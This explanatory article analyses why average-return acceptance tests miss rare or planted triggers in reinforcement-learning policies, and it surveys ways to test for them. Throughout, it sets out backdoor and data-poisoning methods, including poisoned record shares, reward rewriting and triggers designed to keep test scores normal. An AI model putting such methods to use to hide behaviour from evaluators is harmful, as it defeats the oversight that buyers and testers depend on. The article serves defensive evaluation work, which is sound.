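# Why return-based acceptance testing misses rare-state triggered behavior in policies

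## What an acceptance test measures and what a trigger is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by collecting rewards. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the program observes to what it does next. Policies can steer robots and cars, play games and manage communication networks. Before a policy goes into use, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough. The evaluation behind that decision is the acceptance test, and it usually relies on the policy's average score over a batch of trial runs. A policy can score well on this test and still fail badly under a rare condition that the trial runs never produced. Somebody may have planted the failure on purpose, or the training data may not have covered that condition.

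### A robot that hops

A standard practice task illustrates the basic terms. Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the documentation page for the task's current version, describes a simulated two-dimensional figure that has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot and must hop to the right. Every 0.008 seconds the policy receives an observation of 11 numbers: the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and the three joints, and six velocities. It returns an action, which consists of three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the joints. The state is everything about the simulated situation, and it can include information that the observation leaves out. For example, the state includes how far the robot has traveled, but the policy does not receive this by default.

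After each action, the simulator computes a reward. In Hopper, the reward is 1 point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in meters per second, minus a tiny penalty for using torque. An episode is one run of at most 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds. It ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 meters or tilts 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. A robot that hops at 2.5 meters per second for the full eight seconds gets about 1,000 points for staying upright and 2,500 for speed, so its return is near 3,500. If it hops just as fast but topples after half a second, its return is about 220.

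### Why testers run the finished policy

In classic reinforcement learning the program learns by trial and error, so the hopping robot falls many times. Those falls are harmless in a simulator, but mistakes elsewhere can hurt people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses medicine as one of its examples, since nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but records of past treatments already exist. Offline reinforcement learning works from such records. The algorithm gets a fixed dataset, in which each entry holds a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state, and it has to produce the best policy it can without acting in the environment. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides datasets of this kind for Hopper and other tasks. One of the Hopper datasets contains a million steps recorded from a policy whose training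 was stopped early.

The person who trains the policy is therefore often not the person who collected the data. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on offline learning, points out that such datasets often come from crowdsourcing or third parties, which makes their integrity very hard to guarantee. A buyer may never see the data at all. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners increasingly take ready-trained policies from vendors or public repositories to save on development, and that some of these policies come only as an interface that accepts observations and returns actions. A policy can be compromised even if its original developer is trustworthy. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who downloads a released policy, trains a hidden behavior into it and publishes it again.

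Such a buyer or developer could in principle estimate a policy's return from the recorded data alone, which is called off-policy evaluation. Fu and colleagues judged it not yet reliable enough for their benchmark. They cite a 2017 contest in advertisement placement where the estimates were so noisy, despite an exceptionally large dataset, that nobody could tell the top entries from the baseline. So they supplied a simulator with each dataset and had researchers run the finished policy in it. Their score is the average return, rescaled so that 0 stands for random actions and 100 for an expert. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, follow the same practice and average over 100 episodes. They also write that developers tend to test the policy in normal scenarios, find that it performs well, and then deploy it.

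The simplest acceptance test runs a policy for 100 episodes and compares its average return with a threshold, which the Farama Foundation page lists as 3,800 for Hopper. The test draws these episodes from the test distribution, which is the probability distribution over starting states, disturbances and opponents. Hopper's default test distribution is very narrow. The robot starts upright with its torso at a height of 1.25 meters, and the simulator shifts each position and velocity by a random amount of at most 0.005. The only other variation comes from any randomness in the policy's own choices. Nobody pushes the robot, the ground stays flat and the sensors never break. A high average return is evidence about how the policy performs in episodes like these.

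### Three forms of trigger

A trigger is a condition under which the policy's behavior changes. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, define it as an attribute of the observation that makes the agent pursue a different goal. If someone planted the trigger deliberately, the policy is backdoored. Researchers have built different kinds of triggers, which testers can usefully group by what has to happen before the behavior changes.

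The simplest trigger is a pattern in one observation. Gong and colleagues overwrote three velocity readings with fixed values in Hopper, and put a white 4-by-4-pixel patch in the corner of a 48-by-48 camera image in a driving task. Altering the policy's input is enough to activate such a trigger, even if nothing in the environment changes.

A trigger can also be a region of states that the robot or vehicle can physically reach. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar et al., 2020) studied an automated car whose job is to dissolve traffic jams. The trigger was a particular combination of positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles, which made the car either drive into the vehicle in front or bring the jam back. The sensor readings are accurate throughout, and a malicious driver nearby can help create the combination. A comparable region in Hopper might be the states in which the torso is low, leaning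 forward and rotating quickly, all at once.

Finally, the trigger can be a sequence of events or of an opponent's moves. *BACKDOORL* (2021) introduced this for two-player contests, in which the victim starts playing to lose once its opponent has made certain moves. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) adds that any opponent who knows the moves can exploit them, and can train a small extra network to pick the best moment to make them. Chen and colleagues note that such sequences may last tens or hundreds of steps. Checking observations one at a time is a poor defense because each may look ordinary. In Hopper, which has no opponent, an equivalent trigger would be three light pushes at fixed intervals.

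The distinctions between these forms are not sharp. Chen and colleagues treat the image patch as a sequence of length one, and *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses only two classes, instant and sequential. The three-way division is still useful because each form has to be tested differently. A tester can easily paste a pattern into a recorded observation, but has to get the robot into a region of states to test it, and has to make a sequence play out in the right order.

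### Planted and accidental triggers

An attacker can plant a trigger through the data by adding it to a small share of the records and making a bad action look worthwhile in those records. The training algorithm then learns to associate the trigger with the bad action. Gong and colleagues altered 10 percent of the dataset and Zhao and colleagues altered 5 percent, both on sets of tasks that included Hopper. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes an attack on policies that learn by imitating an expert. It leaves the expert's recorded actions unchanged, so a reviewer who looked only for wrong actions would find none.

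A trigger can arise by accident, without an attacker, where the training data barely covers part of the state space. Levine and colleagues explain why offline learning is prone to this. A policy that differs at all from the one that generated the data will visit different states, and it may be accurate on the recorded states but not on the new ones. They illustrate the problem with a result on imitation learning. Suppose the data records the correct action for every state, and the trained policy errs with probability ε on states like those. Over an episode of H steps, the best general bound on the expected number of mistakes still grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead the policy into unfamiliar states, where it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. If the policy could instead collect new states by acting and learn the correct actions for them too, the bound would grow only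 as Hε. For 1,000 steps and an error probability of 1 in 10,000, the two bounds are 100 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring a constant factor.

These are worst cases, and plenty of offline policies do much better. But the mechanism fits the hopping robot well. The million steps in the Hopper dataset come from one mediocre policy in an environment without pushes, so they contain little information about how to recover from a hard push at mid-hop. If the trained policy handles that push badly, the push is a trigger for the tester's purposes, even though nobody intended it.

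### Exposure and conditional failure

Three probabilities describe how a trigger shows up in a test. The exposure rate, q, is the probability that an episode contains the trigger for long enough to matter. The conditional failure rate, h, is the probability that an episode fails, given that it contains the trigger. The failure probability, p, is the probability that an episode fails at all. If nothing but the trigger causes failures, then

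p = q × h.

If, in a Hopper test with random shoves, the robot enters the bad region in 1 episode in 500 and falls in 80 percent of those episodes, then q = 0.002, h = 0.8 and p = 0.0016.

The definition of q needs the words "for long enough" because a brief exposure to the trigger may do limited harm. One of Gong and colleagues' Hopper policies had an average return of 3,331 without the trigger, 2,514 when the trigger lasted 5 steps and 1,552 when it lasted 20. The value of q depends on the trigger, the test distribution and the policy, because the policy's own actions help determine which states it reaches.

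Real policies also fail for ordinary reasons. If episodes without the trigger fail at a rate b, the full formula is p = q × h + (1 − q) × b. Ashcraft and Karra trained an agent to cross a grid to a green square without stepping into lava. The trigger was a cross or T shape that the lava squares sometimes form. The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it, so b is about 0.03 and h is about 0.94. If the generator of test layouts produces the shape once in 200 episodes, the failure probability is 0.0346, compared with 0.03 for the same agent with no trigger in it, even though the agent almost always fails when the shape appears.

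### Rare triggers and absent triggers

In the lava example q is small but positive. It can also be exactly zero, and this changes what a test can do.

In the research on attacks, Ashcraft and Karra make a similar distinction between in-distribution triggers, which are patterns the environment can produce by itself, and simple triggers, which it cannot produce. The lava shape is an in-distribution trigger, while an artificially grayed-out corner in a camera image is a simple trigger. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, assume for their proofs that the sets of triggered and normal states do not overlap. They add that in practice an attack can still succeed without this assumption, as long as the triggered states are rare enough during normal training.

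For someone who has to accept or reject a policy, what matters is whether the test distribution ever produces the trigger, and that distribution is usually much narrower than what the environment allows. A shove to the Hopper is physically possible, but its exposure rate under the default test is zero. A trigger that requires a torso angle of 0.5 radians also has an exposure rate of zero, because the episode ends as soon as the angle reaches 0.2 and the policy never has to act on such an observation. The policy might have to act on one outside the test if the operator has used the simulator's setting to switch off that stopping rule, or if a faulty or tampered sensor reports the wrong angle.

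It is hard to say how rare some triggers are. The three velocity values in Gong and colleagues' Hopper trigger were the medians of the dataset, so each is ordinary on its own, but all three will practically never occur together exactly. Zhao and colleagues set one reading to its 95th percentile and left the related readings as they were, which produces a very unusual combination of individually normal readings. Readings close to the planted ones may well set off some of the same behavior, because a neural network does not check for exact equality. How close they have to be varies by policy. A tester who does not know the trigger usually cannot tell whether its exposure rate is one in a thousand, one in a billion or zero.

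If the trigger is rare, p is positive and a long enough test will eventually include the trigger. If the trigger is absent from the test distribution, p = 0 × h = 0, which is the correct failure probability under that distribution. Ten million more episodes from the same distribution would not reveal the failure, so the tester has to change what goes into the episodes. An attacker who knows the trigger and can present it at will makes q equal to 1, and the policy then fails at the rate h.

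## Why a high average return leaves trigger states untested

An average return mixes episodes that contain the trigger with episodes that do not. Call the policy's average return in episodes without the trigger its normal return, and its average in episodes with the trigger its triggered return. A share q of all episodes contains the trigger, so

mean return = (1 − q) × normal return + q × triggered return.

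The same formula can be written as the normal return minus q × (normal return − triggered return). The trigger therefore lowers the mean by its exposure rate times the return lost in one triggered episode. A disastrous trigger that almost never appears can lower the mean less than a mild one that appears often.

Gong and colleagues trained a Hopper policy on altered data using behavior cloning, which means imitating the recorded actions. Its return averaged 3,544 without the trigger and 699 when the trigger lasted 20 steps. If the trigger appears in 1 episode in 10,000, the mean falls by 2,845 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.28 points. A measured average also varies by chance. If single returns have a standard deviation of 100 (an assumed figure), the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of 100 ÷ √100 = 10 points, about 35 times the drop the tester would need to notice.

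About 99 percent of such tests contain no triggered episode. In the remaining 1 percent, a single return of 699 lowers the average by 28 points, to roughly 3,516. If the pass mark is 3,000, the policy still passes, and its mean stays above that mark until the trigger appears in 19 percent of episodes. A tester who also checked the lowest return would notice the 699 without running more episodes, but only if the test happened to contain it.

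### Policies that no number of episodes can tell apart

When q is exactly zero, no analysis of the test results can help, including looking at the lowest return. For example, a policy B could act exactly like a good Hopper policy A, except that it applies full torque at all three joints when the torso angle is above 0.5 radians. The torso never reaches that angle in the default test, so the extra rule is never triggered.

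The probability of any particular episode is a product. It starts with the probability of the starting state, and each step then multiplies it by two more factors:

P(action | observation) × P(next state | state, action).

The first factor comes from the policy and the second from the environment. A and B differ only in the first, and only for observations that the test never produces, so every episode that can occur in the test has the same probability under both. The returns therefore have the same distribution, as do the lowest return, the joint torques, the video recordings and anything else a tester could compute from the episodes. An acceptance rule that passes A 95 percent of the time also passes B 95 percent of the time, however many episodes it uses.

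A similar limit holds when q is small but positive. If A and B run with the same random numbers, their episodes are identical until the trigger appears. The probability that it appears at least once in n episodes is at most n × q, provided q includes even brief appearances. The two policies' chances of passing can therefore differ by at most n × q, whatever statistic the test computes from the episodes. With 100 episodes and a trigger that appears in 1 episode in 10,000, the difference is at most one percentage point.

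The argument applies only to evidence from running the policy under one fixed test distribution. A tester can still change that distribution, inspect the training data or examine the network.

### What the average does establish

For episodes like those in the test, a high average return is good evidence, and there is a guarantee to back it up. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, and Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, apply it to reinforcement learning. If all returns lie within a range of width a, and the tester runs n independent episodes, the probability that the measured average exceeds the true mean by ε or more is at most

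exp(−2nε² ÷ a²).

To keep this probability below δ, the tester needs at least a² × ln(1/δ) ÷ (2ε²) episodes.

Suppose that Hopper returns lie between 0 and 4,000 and that 100 episodes average 3,544. With δ = 0.05, the margin ε is 490 points, so the tester can state with 95 percent confidence that the mean return under the test distribution is at least 3,054. Reducing the margin to 100 points would take about 2,400 episodes. This bound is equally valid for backdoored and clean policies because it concerns only the mean. The behavior-cloning policy would also have a mean of 3,054 if the trigger appeared in 17 percent of its episodes.

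Many testers would calculate the margin from the standard error instead, which gives about 16 points rather than 490 if the standard deviation is 100. But they have to estimate that standard deviation from the same 100 episodes, so if none of them contains a failure, the estimate doesn't account for failures either. Hoeffding's margin is wide because it allows for low returns that don't appear in the sample.

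The guarantee weakens quickly when a failure carries a very large penalty, because the range a must include the worst possible return. Suppose the robot works near people, and its designer subtracts 1,000,000 points for any episode in which it injures somebody. The range is now about 251 times as wide. Since the required number of episodes grows with a², achieving the same 490-point margin takes 6.3 million episodes instead of 100.

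Sharper inequalities than Hoeffding's can reduce this number, but they cannot remove the underlying problem. If the robot injures somebody in 1 episode in 200, its true mean return is 3,544 − 5,000 = −1,456, but 61 percent of 100-episode tests contain no injury and have an average near 3,544. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one at-fault crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If the car makes one-mile trips, estimating the mean to a fixed precision takes 10¹⁶ times as many trips as it would if a crash counted no more than an ordinary trip.

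Under Hopper's standard reward, a robot that falls loses only the points it would still have earned. This keeps the range of returns small and the mean easy to estimate, but the mean then barely reflects how much harm a failure does. If the designer includes that harm in the reward, the mean becomes the right quantity to know, but a test of ordinary size cannot measure it.

### Can training produce such a policy?

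Policy B above is artificial, because someone made it by attaching a rule to a good policy. A trained network has no separate list of rules, so one might reasonably expect a network that behaves well in thousands of states to behave well in most others. Experiments with planted triggers test whether ordinary training can produce a policy that behaves well in the test and badly elsewhere.

BAFFLE, which Gong and colleagues first posted in 2022, was the first such demonstration for offline reinforcement learning. The attacker alters only the dataset, not the training algorithm or the environment. The attacker must first find out what bad behavior looks like. To do this, Gong and colleagues ran an offline learning algorithm with its objective reversed to produce a policy that minimizes the return. On Hopper, this policy scored 252. Low-reward records in the dataset are not enough, because the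 dataset usually comes from a reasonably competent policy, and labeling an action with a low reward only teaches the new policy to avoid it.

They then picked 10 percent of the records at random. In each, they added the trigger to the observation, replaced the recorded action with the one the bad policy would take, and set the reward to a value higher than 75 percent of the rewards in the dataset. They avoided the highest rewards because many of those would look suspicious.

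Gong and colleagues did this for Hopper, two other simulated robots called Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, and a driving task called Carla-Lane. They trained policies on each dataset with nine offline algorithms and gave each policy the usual 100 test episodes. Without the trigger, the policies scored on average 3.4 percent less than policies trained on clean data. The loss was 9.6 percent on Hopper, where one erratic algorithm lost about 35 percent, and 3 percent or less on the other tasks. When the trigger appeared once for 20 steps, the average score fell by 63 percent on Hopper, 54 percent on Half-Cheetah, 65 percent on Walker2D and 47 percent on Carla-Lane.

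These percentages are based on a rescaled return, where the deliberately bad policy scores 0 and the best clean policy scores 1. The behavior-cloning policy's return fell from 3,544 to 699, a drop of 80 percent in raw points and 86 percent on the rescaled measure.

The averages also include some policies that no tester would have accepted. One algorithm scored only 496 on Hopper without any trigger, and the trigger made no real difference to it. The policies that would pass are more informative. Four of the nine Hopper policies had normal returns between 3,544 and 3,578, while the best policy trained on clean data scored 3,559. A buyer who compared those returns would have found nothing wrong with the four altered policies, but all four fell below 1,000 under the 20-step trigger.

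Gong and colleagues tested whether overwriting three sensor readings would disrupt any policy by showing the trigger to clean policies once every 20 steps. The clean policies' scores fell by 3.3 percent on average, compared with 27.4 percent for the policies trained on altered data, so most of the damage came from what the latter had learned.

The effect was uneven, however, and one of the driving policies lost only 9 percent under the 20-step trigger. The exposure rate of 1 in 10,000 used above is only illustrative, since Gong and colleagues inserted the trigger themselves and did not measure how often it would occur naturally.

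### When hiding the trigger costs nothing

BAFFLE's policies lost a little normal return, which a precise enough test might detect. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues proved that their attack causes no such loss under idealized conditions.

The attacker edits the recorded states and rewards after each episode of an ordinary trial-and-error training run to make the policy take one fixed target action whenever the trigger is present. The proof describes the edited training data as a modified task. At each step of this task, the learner has a small probability of seeing the next state with the trigger added, and the attacker rewrites the rewards around that state.

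The proof relies on the value of a state, which is the expected sum of future rewards from that state onward. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1. In a triggered state, the attacker pays 1 point for the target action and 0 for any other, and then subtracts γ times the value of whatever state comes next. The value of the triggered state is therefore the average, over the policy's possible actions, of

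(1 or 0) − γ × value of next state + γ × value of next state.

The last two terms cancel, which leaves the probability that the policy takes the target action. Nothing that happens afterward matters, so the best policy always takes the target action in a triggered state, even if that drives the car off the road.

Without a correction, these rewards would also distort the learner's value estimates for normal states that lead to triggered ones. The attacker therefore adjusts the reward one step earlier, replacing the value of the triggered state with the value of the same state without the trigger. Every normal state then has exactly the same value as in the original task.

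Two theorems establish that a policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there, and optimal in the normal states if and only if it is optimal in the original, trigger-free task. Training that fully succeeds on the modified task therefore produces a policy that takes the target action whenever the trigger is present and achieves the highest possible return when it is absent.

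The theorems depend on several assumptions:

- No triggered state ever occurs in the normal task.
- Each triggered state corresponds to exactly one normal state.
- The attacker knows the current policy's value in every state and can make the rewards as large or small as necessary.
- Training actually reaches an optimal policy.

The proofs also cover all possible policies, so a policy's behavior in one state can be chosen without affecting its behavior in others. Neural networks do not guarantee this independence.

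In practice the attacker has to estimate the values from finished episodes, but the attack still worked well in experiments on six tasks, including video games, simulated driving and stock trading. On all six, the policies took the target action 100 percent of the time when Rathbun and colleagues added the trigger to the observations, while keeping at least 96.5 percent of a clean policy's return.

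A backdoor attack that alters rewards can fail if the altered rewards are too large. A developer who watches the training data may notice rewards that the task could never produce, and many training programs clip large rewards automatically. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) describes an attack that avoids this problem by keeping every reward within the task's natural limits. The attacker looks for moments when the learner took a good action, adds the trigger to the stored observation and changes the stored action to the target action. The learner then credits the target action with the good outcome that followed.

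They proved the same two results for the idealized version of this attack. The target action is optimal in every triggered state, and a policy is optimal in the normal states exactly when it is optimal in the original task. They again assume that triggered and normal states do not overlap, that they match one to one, and that training reaches an optimal policy. They also assume a finite set of actions, which rules out Hopper's continuous torques. The idealized attacker must know the best action in every state.

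With rewards held within their natural limits, the practical version of the attack reached 100 percent success on five of seven tasks, 93 percent on defending a computer network, and 62 percent on highway merging. On the merging task, the policies that obeyed the trigger 62 percent of the time had an average normal return of 14.85. Under the same limits, policies from two older attacks almost never obeyed the trigger, and their returns averaged 15.14 and 15.11. A tester relying on return would have to treat a 2 percent difference as a sign of tampering.

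Both pairs of theorems cover attackers who interfere with trial-and-error training, so they do not apply to BAFFLE, where the attacker only supplies a dataset. They do show that a hidden behavior does not always reduce normal return. They also imply that better training does not help the tester, because the difference in return between a backdoored policy and a clean one shrinks as training approaches the optimum.

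### Scores from later attacks

The evidence for offline learning remains experimental. Zhao and colleagues' CS-GBA attack alters 5 percent of the records, choosing those on which a value-estimating network trained on clean data has the largest prediction errors, since these have the most influence on learning. The attack also uses bad actions that stay close to the recorded ones. This closeness matters against algorithms such as conservative Q-learning, which penalizes actions that are not in the dataset and so tends to filter out cruder attacks. The following average returns are for policies trained with conservative Q-learning.

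| Task | No trigger | Trigger every 10 steps | Trigger every 50 steps | One 20-step burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,430 | 452 | 3,176 | 1,791 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,726 | 2,873 | 4,266 | 4,371 |
| Hopper | 1,941 | 33 | 1,930 | 1,256 |

The Hopper policy loses almost all of its return when the trigger appears every 10 steps but almost none when it appears every 50. HalfCheetah, a more stable robot, loses only about 8 percent under the 20-step burst. So even a test that includes the trigger can produce a nearly normal average return if the trigger appears too rarely or the robot recovers easily.

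A tester can also measure safety separately from reward. Safe reinforcement learning does this by assigning a cost to unsafe events and requiring the policy's average cost per episode to stay below a limit. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacked policies of this kind. Simulated robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazard zones, with an average cost of at most 25. The trigger was five vases arranged in a cross. Normal layouts place the vases at random, so this arrangement practically never occurs by chance.

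Guo and colleagues trained the policy to act like a safe policy in normal layouts and like a reckless, reward-only policy when the vases formed the cross. One of the resulting policies, for a simple robot called Point, had an average cost of 22.9 over 100 normal episodes, within the limit. With the trigger, its average cost rose to 55.2. Its average return also rose, from 21.0 to 24.3, because cutting through hazard zones is a quicker way to the goal. A tester who monitored only the return would have seen an improvement in the episodes that contained the trigger.

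The clean, safe policy that Guo and colleagues used as the model for normal behavior had an average cost of 28.2 in normal layouts, which is over the limit. A tester choosing between the two policies by safety score would have rejected the clean policy and accepted the backdoored one.

Guo and colleagues tried 45 combinations of robot, safe algorithm and trigger frequency during training. In 40 of them, the policy met their criteria, which were that the trigger raised the average cost from within the limit to above it without lowering the return. Costs varied a great deal between episodes, so some of the narrower passes could fail if the experiment were repeated.

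### Normal scores are part of the design

Attackers design these policies to score well without their triggers. Gong and colleagues write the attacker's goal as minimizing the sum of two distances, one from a normal policy in normal states and the other from a bad policy in triggered states. Minimizing the first distance amounts to passing the acceptance test. Rathbun and colleagues define stealth as having the same value as a normally trained policy in the trigger-free task, and Guo and colleagues include the safety limit in their definition.

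Attackers also discard versions that fail this requirement. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the share of altered records to 10 percent, the Hopper policy's normal return fell from 1,941 to 937, so they kept the smaller share. They also ran BAFFLE against conservative Q-learning on their Hopper dataset, where it produced a policy with a normal return of 951, about half of what a clean policy achieves. They counted this as a failed attack, since the policy was visibly broken. (Gong and colleagues had reported 3,075 for the same algorithm, but with a different Hopper dataset that included expert data.)

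A return test catches attacks that sharply lower a policy's return. In the *SleeperNets* experiments, an older attack left a car-racing policy with only 27 percent of its normal return, too low to pass any sensible threshold. But a competent attacker can run the same test before releasing the policy and try again if the score is too low.

How much a pass should reassure the tester depends on how often backdoored policies fail. Suppose that 1 in 100 policies in a public repository is backdoored and that 95 percent of clean policies pass the test. If half of the backdoored policies fail, about 1 in 190 accepted policies is backdoored, so the test almost halves the risk. If 95 percent of backdoored policies pass too, 1 in 100 accepted policies is still backdoored, and a pass is no evidence that a policy is clean.

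Ordinary development tends to leave accidental triggers where a test will miss them, though the effect is milder than when someone designs a trigger to escape the test. Failures that occur in test episodes lower the score, so developers notice them and either fix them or pick another version of the policy. The remaining failures tend to lie in states that the test rarely or never visits. Uesato and colleagues trained a policy to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet, saved 50 versions at regular intervals during training, and ran each for 160,000 episodes to estimate how often it fell. Average return usually rises fairly steadily during training, but reliability went up and down from one version to the next, and the final version was not a robust choice.

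## Choosing what counts as failure and which conditions to test

A tester who no longer relies on average return must decide what counts as a failed episode and how to generate episodes before running any. The failure probability p is undefined until both are fixed. A poor choice of either can make the measured p zero even when the policy has a serious trigger.

### Replacing the average with a yes-or-no failure

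In software testing, an "oracle" is a rule that decides whether a program behaved correctly. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni et al., 2025) applies the idea to policies, using a rule that takes the complete record of an episode and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. A single return of 699 alongside 99 returns near 3,544 barely changes the average, but such a rule marks that episode as a failure, which somebody will then investigate.

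A yes-or-no definition of failure also allows a tighter guarantee than average return does. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance procedure for policies that a vendor delivers as a sealed program or a remote service. One of its test policies steers a simulated robot past hazards to a goal. The policy's return averaged 21.7 over 10,000 episodes, but Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the true mean is above −278, because the calculation allows for returns that span 20,000 points. The same policy failed in 2.9 percent of episodes, and its true failure probability is guaranteed to be at most 3.3 percent.

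The tester still has to define failure. Falling is easy to detect and covers most of what can go wrong in Hopper, but it is a less suitable criterion for other robots. According to Gong and colleagues, the worst policy for Half-Cheetah runs backward as fast as possible, which it can do without falling. Similarly, a collision rule detects a trigger that makes a car drive into the vehicle in front, but misses one that makes the car bring back a traffic jam.

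A more general rule is to fail every episode whose return is below a fixed minimum. Running backward lowers the return, so this rule catches it even if the tester never thought of it. But the rule misses any harm that the reward does not penalize. One of Guo and colleagues' backdoored policies for the Point robot had an average return of 15.9 in normal episodes and 21.7 when the vases formed the trigger, while its average safety cost rose from 22.6 to 45.9. The triggered returns also varied less. If both sets of returns roughly follow a bell curve, a minimum of 10 would fail about 22 percent of the normal episodes and less than 1 percent of the triggered ones.

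Policies without a backdoor can also cause this kind of harm. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) disturbed the observations of policies trained to respect safety limits. Disturbances chosen to maximize the reward made the policies behave unsafely while keeping the return high, so a minimum-return test would have missed the problem.

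To catch such cases, the tester can fail any episode whose total safety cost exceeds a budget, but the results depend heavily on the size of that budget. GS and colleagues use a budget of 100 per episode, although they had trained their safety-aware policies to keep the average cost near 25. On similar tasks, the highest of Guo and colleagues' 45 triggered averages was 55.2. Costs cannot be negative, so for the policy with a triggered average of 45.9, at most 46 percent of triggered episodes can exceed 100, and more than half would pass. A budget of 25 would catch many more of them, but it would also fail many normal episodes, whose costs average 22.6 and vary widely.

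GS and colleagues tried several budgets on the goal-reaching policy under small disturbances. Averaged over nine settings, the upper bound on its failure probability was 47.5 percent with a budget of 25, 19.9 percent with 50 and 3.3 percent with 100. With a pass mark of 5 percent, the same policy would fail with a budget of 50 and pass with 100. The tester should therefore choose the budget before seeing any results, based on how much harm the application can tolerate.

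A cost limit can also miss failures, because a robot that does nothing rarely does anything unsafe. Another of GS and colleagues' policies controls a four-legged robot in the SafetyAnt task, where the cost penalizes moving too fast. When they added sensor noise, the robot failed at its task in 92 percent of episodes but never exceeded the cost limit.

Their unified failure metric closes this gap by counting an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal, breaks the safety budget, or both. One policy for a simulated car missed its goal in 1.6 percent of episodes and broke the budget in 3.0 percent. With a threshold of 5 percent, it would have passed a separate test for either kind of failure. It failed the combined test because, although its combined failure rate was 4.6 percent, the upper bound on that rate was 5.1 percent, which exceeded the threshold.

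The combined rate treats a missed goal and a dangerous collision as equally bad. A tester who can tolerate 5 percent missed goals probably cannot tolerate 5 percent collisions. It is better to also count each kind of failure separately and set a much stricter threshold for the dangerous ones. No version of the rule covers harm that neither the goal nor the cost includes.

### What each change to the test can expose

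The other choice is the test distribution. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides states into three kinds. On-policy states are those the policy itself tends to reach from the usual start, and off-policy states are those that only some other policy would reach from there. Unreachable states are valid, but no policy gets to them from the usual start. An ordinary acceptance test covers only the on-policy states.

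Their experiments used Amidar, a video game in which the player earns points by traversing the segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They trained an agent to play well from the standard start, without planting a trigger. They then filled in one segment before the game began, without searching for a difficult state. This left the board slightly closer to completion, but the agent's score fell by a factor of about ten, and in many of the altered games it mostly stood still.

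The easiest change is to vary the starting states more widely. This can expose a trigger that covers a region of states, but it is much less likely to produce an exact arrangement such as Guo and colleagues' cross of vases.

Weaker motors, heavier limbs, changed friction and delayed commands also push the robot into unfamiliar states in the middle of an episode. It is hard to predict which changes will matter. One car policy in the CORE-RL experiments failed in 20 percent of normal episodes. When GS and colleagues delayed its actions by five steps, the failure rate fell to 12 percent, but a layout change that they call mild raised it to 91 percent. None of these changes adds a pattern to the observation, such as a white patch in the corner of an image, that the sensors could not otherwise produce.

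Sensor noise alters the observation directly, so it could create a trigger pattern, but only if it pushed the right readings to the right values at the same moment. Adding noise is a better test for general fragility than for one specific trigger pattern.

When a trigger consists of an opponent's moves, a test can expose it only if the opponent makes those moves. If every test episode uses the same opponent, the exposure rate is close to 0 or 1, depending on how that opponent plays. A varied pool of opponents is safer, and it should include weak and erratic ones, because the triggering moves may be bad ones. For a robot without opponents, the tester can script timed pushes or other events.

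The tester can also reset the simulator to a chosen state. Witty and colleagues generated such states by letting the agent play for a while and then forcing it to take 10 or 20 random actions, by taking states from games that people had played, and by handing the agent control midway through another agent's game. Betten and colleagues store each test as a state plus a random seed that fixes all later randomness in the simulator, so every failure is repeatable and other policies can be tested in exactly the same situation.

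Resets work well for regions of states, but they have two limitations. First, if the policy has a memory or receives several past observations at once, the tester must also supply a matching history, and a sequence trigger may lie entirely in that history. Second, if a policy fails in 80 percent of episodes started from a certain state, the tester learns that the conditional failure rate h for that state is about 0.8, but not how often the state would occur in use.

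Testing a suspected trigger once may not be enough either. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes attacks on a real TurtleBot3 wheeled robot in which the attacker could alter the camera image but not the other sensor readings. Fixed triggers often failed because the other readings kept changing. A tester who pastes a suspicious patch into one image and sees no effect should repeat the test with many varied readings from the other sensors.

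### Replaying recorded states

If the training data is available, it is a good source of test observations. Gong and colleagues' attack puts the trigger into 10 percent of the records, so a tester who draws 30 records at random has a 96 percent chance of getting at least one with the trigger. The tester can feed the recorded observations to the policy and see what it does, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

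This works for triggers that an attacker planted through that dataset. It does not help if the attacker interfered with the training run or altered the finished policy, because the trigger may not appear in the data. It is also poor at finding accidental triggers, which tend to lie in regions the data barely covers.

A tester using replay must also recognize bad actions, which requires a reference other than the dataset. An altered record pairs a bad action with a high reward, so a backdoored policy that repeats the action appears to agree with a successful example.

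One option is to compare the policy under test with one the tester already trusts. If the simulator can reproduce the recorded state, both policies can start from it. This comparison also guards against impossible tests. If the Hopper starts just above the height limit and is dropping fast, every policy will fail, so a failure there is not evidence of a fault in the policy under test. Betten and colleagues therefore keep a test state only if at least one of their policies passes from it.

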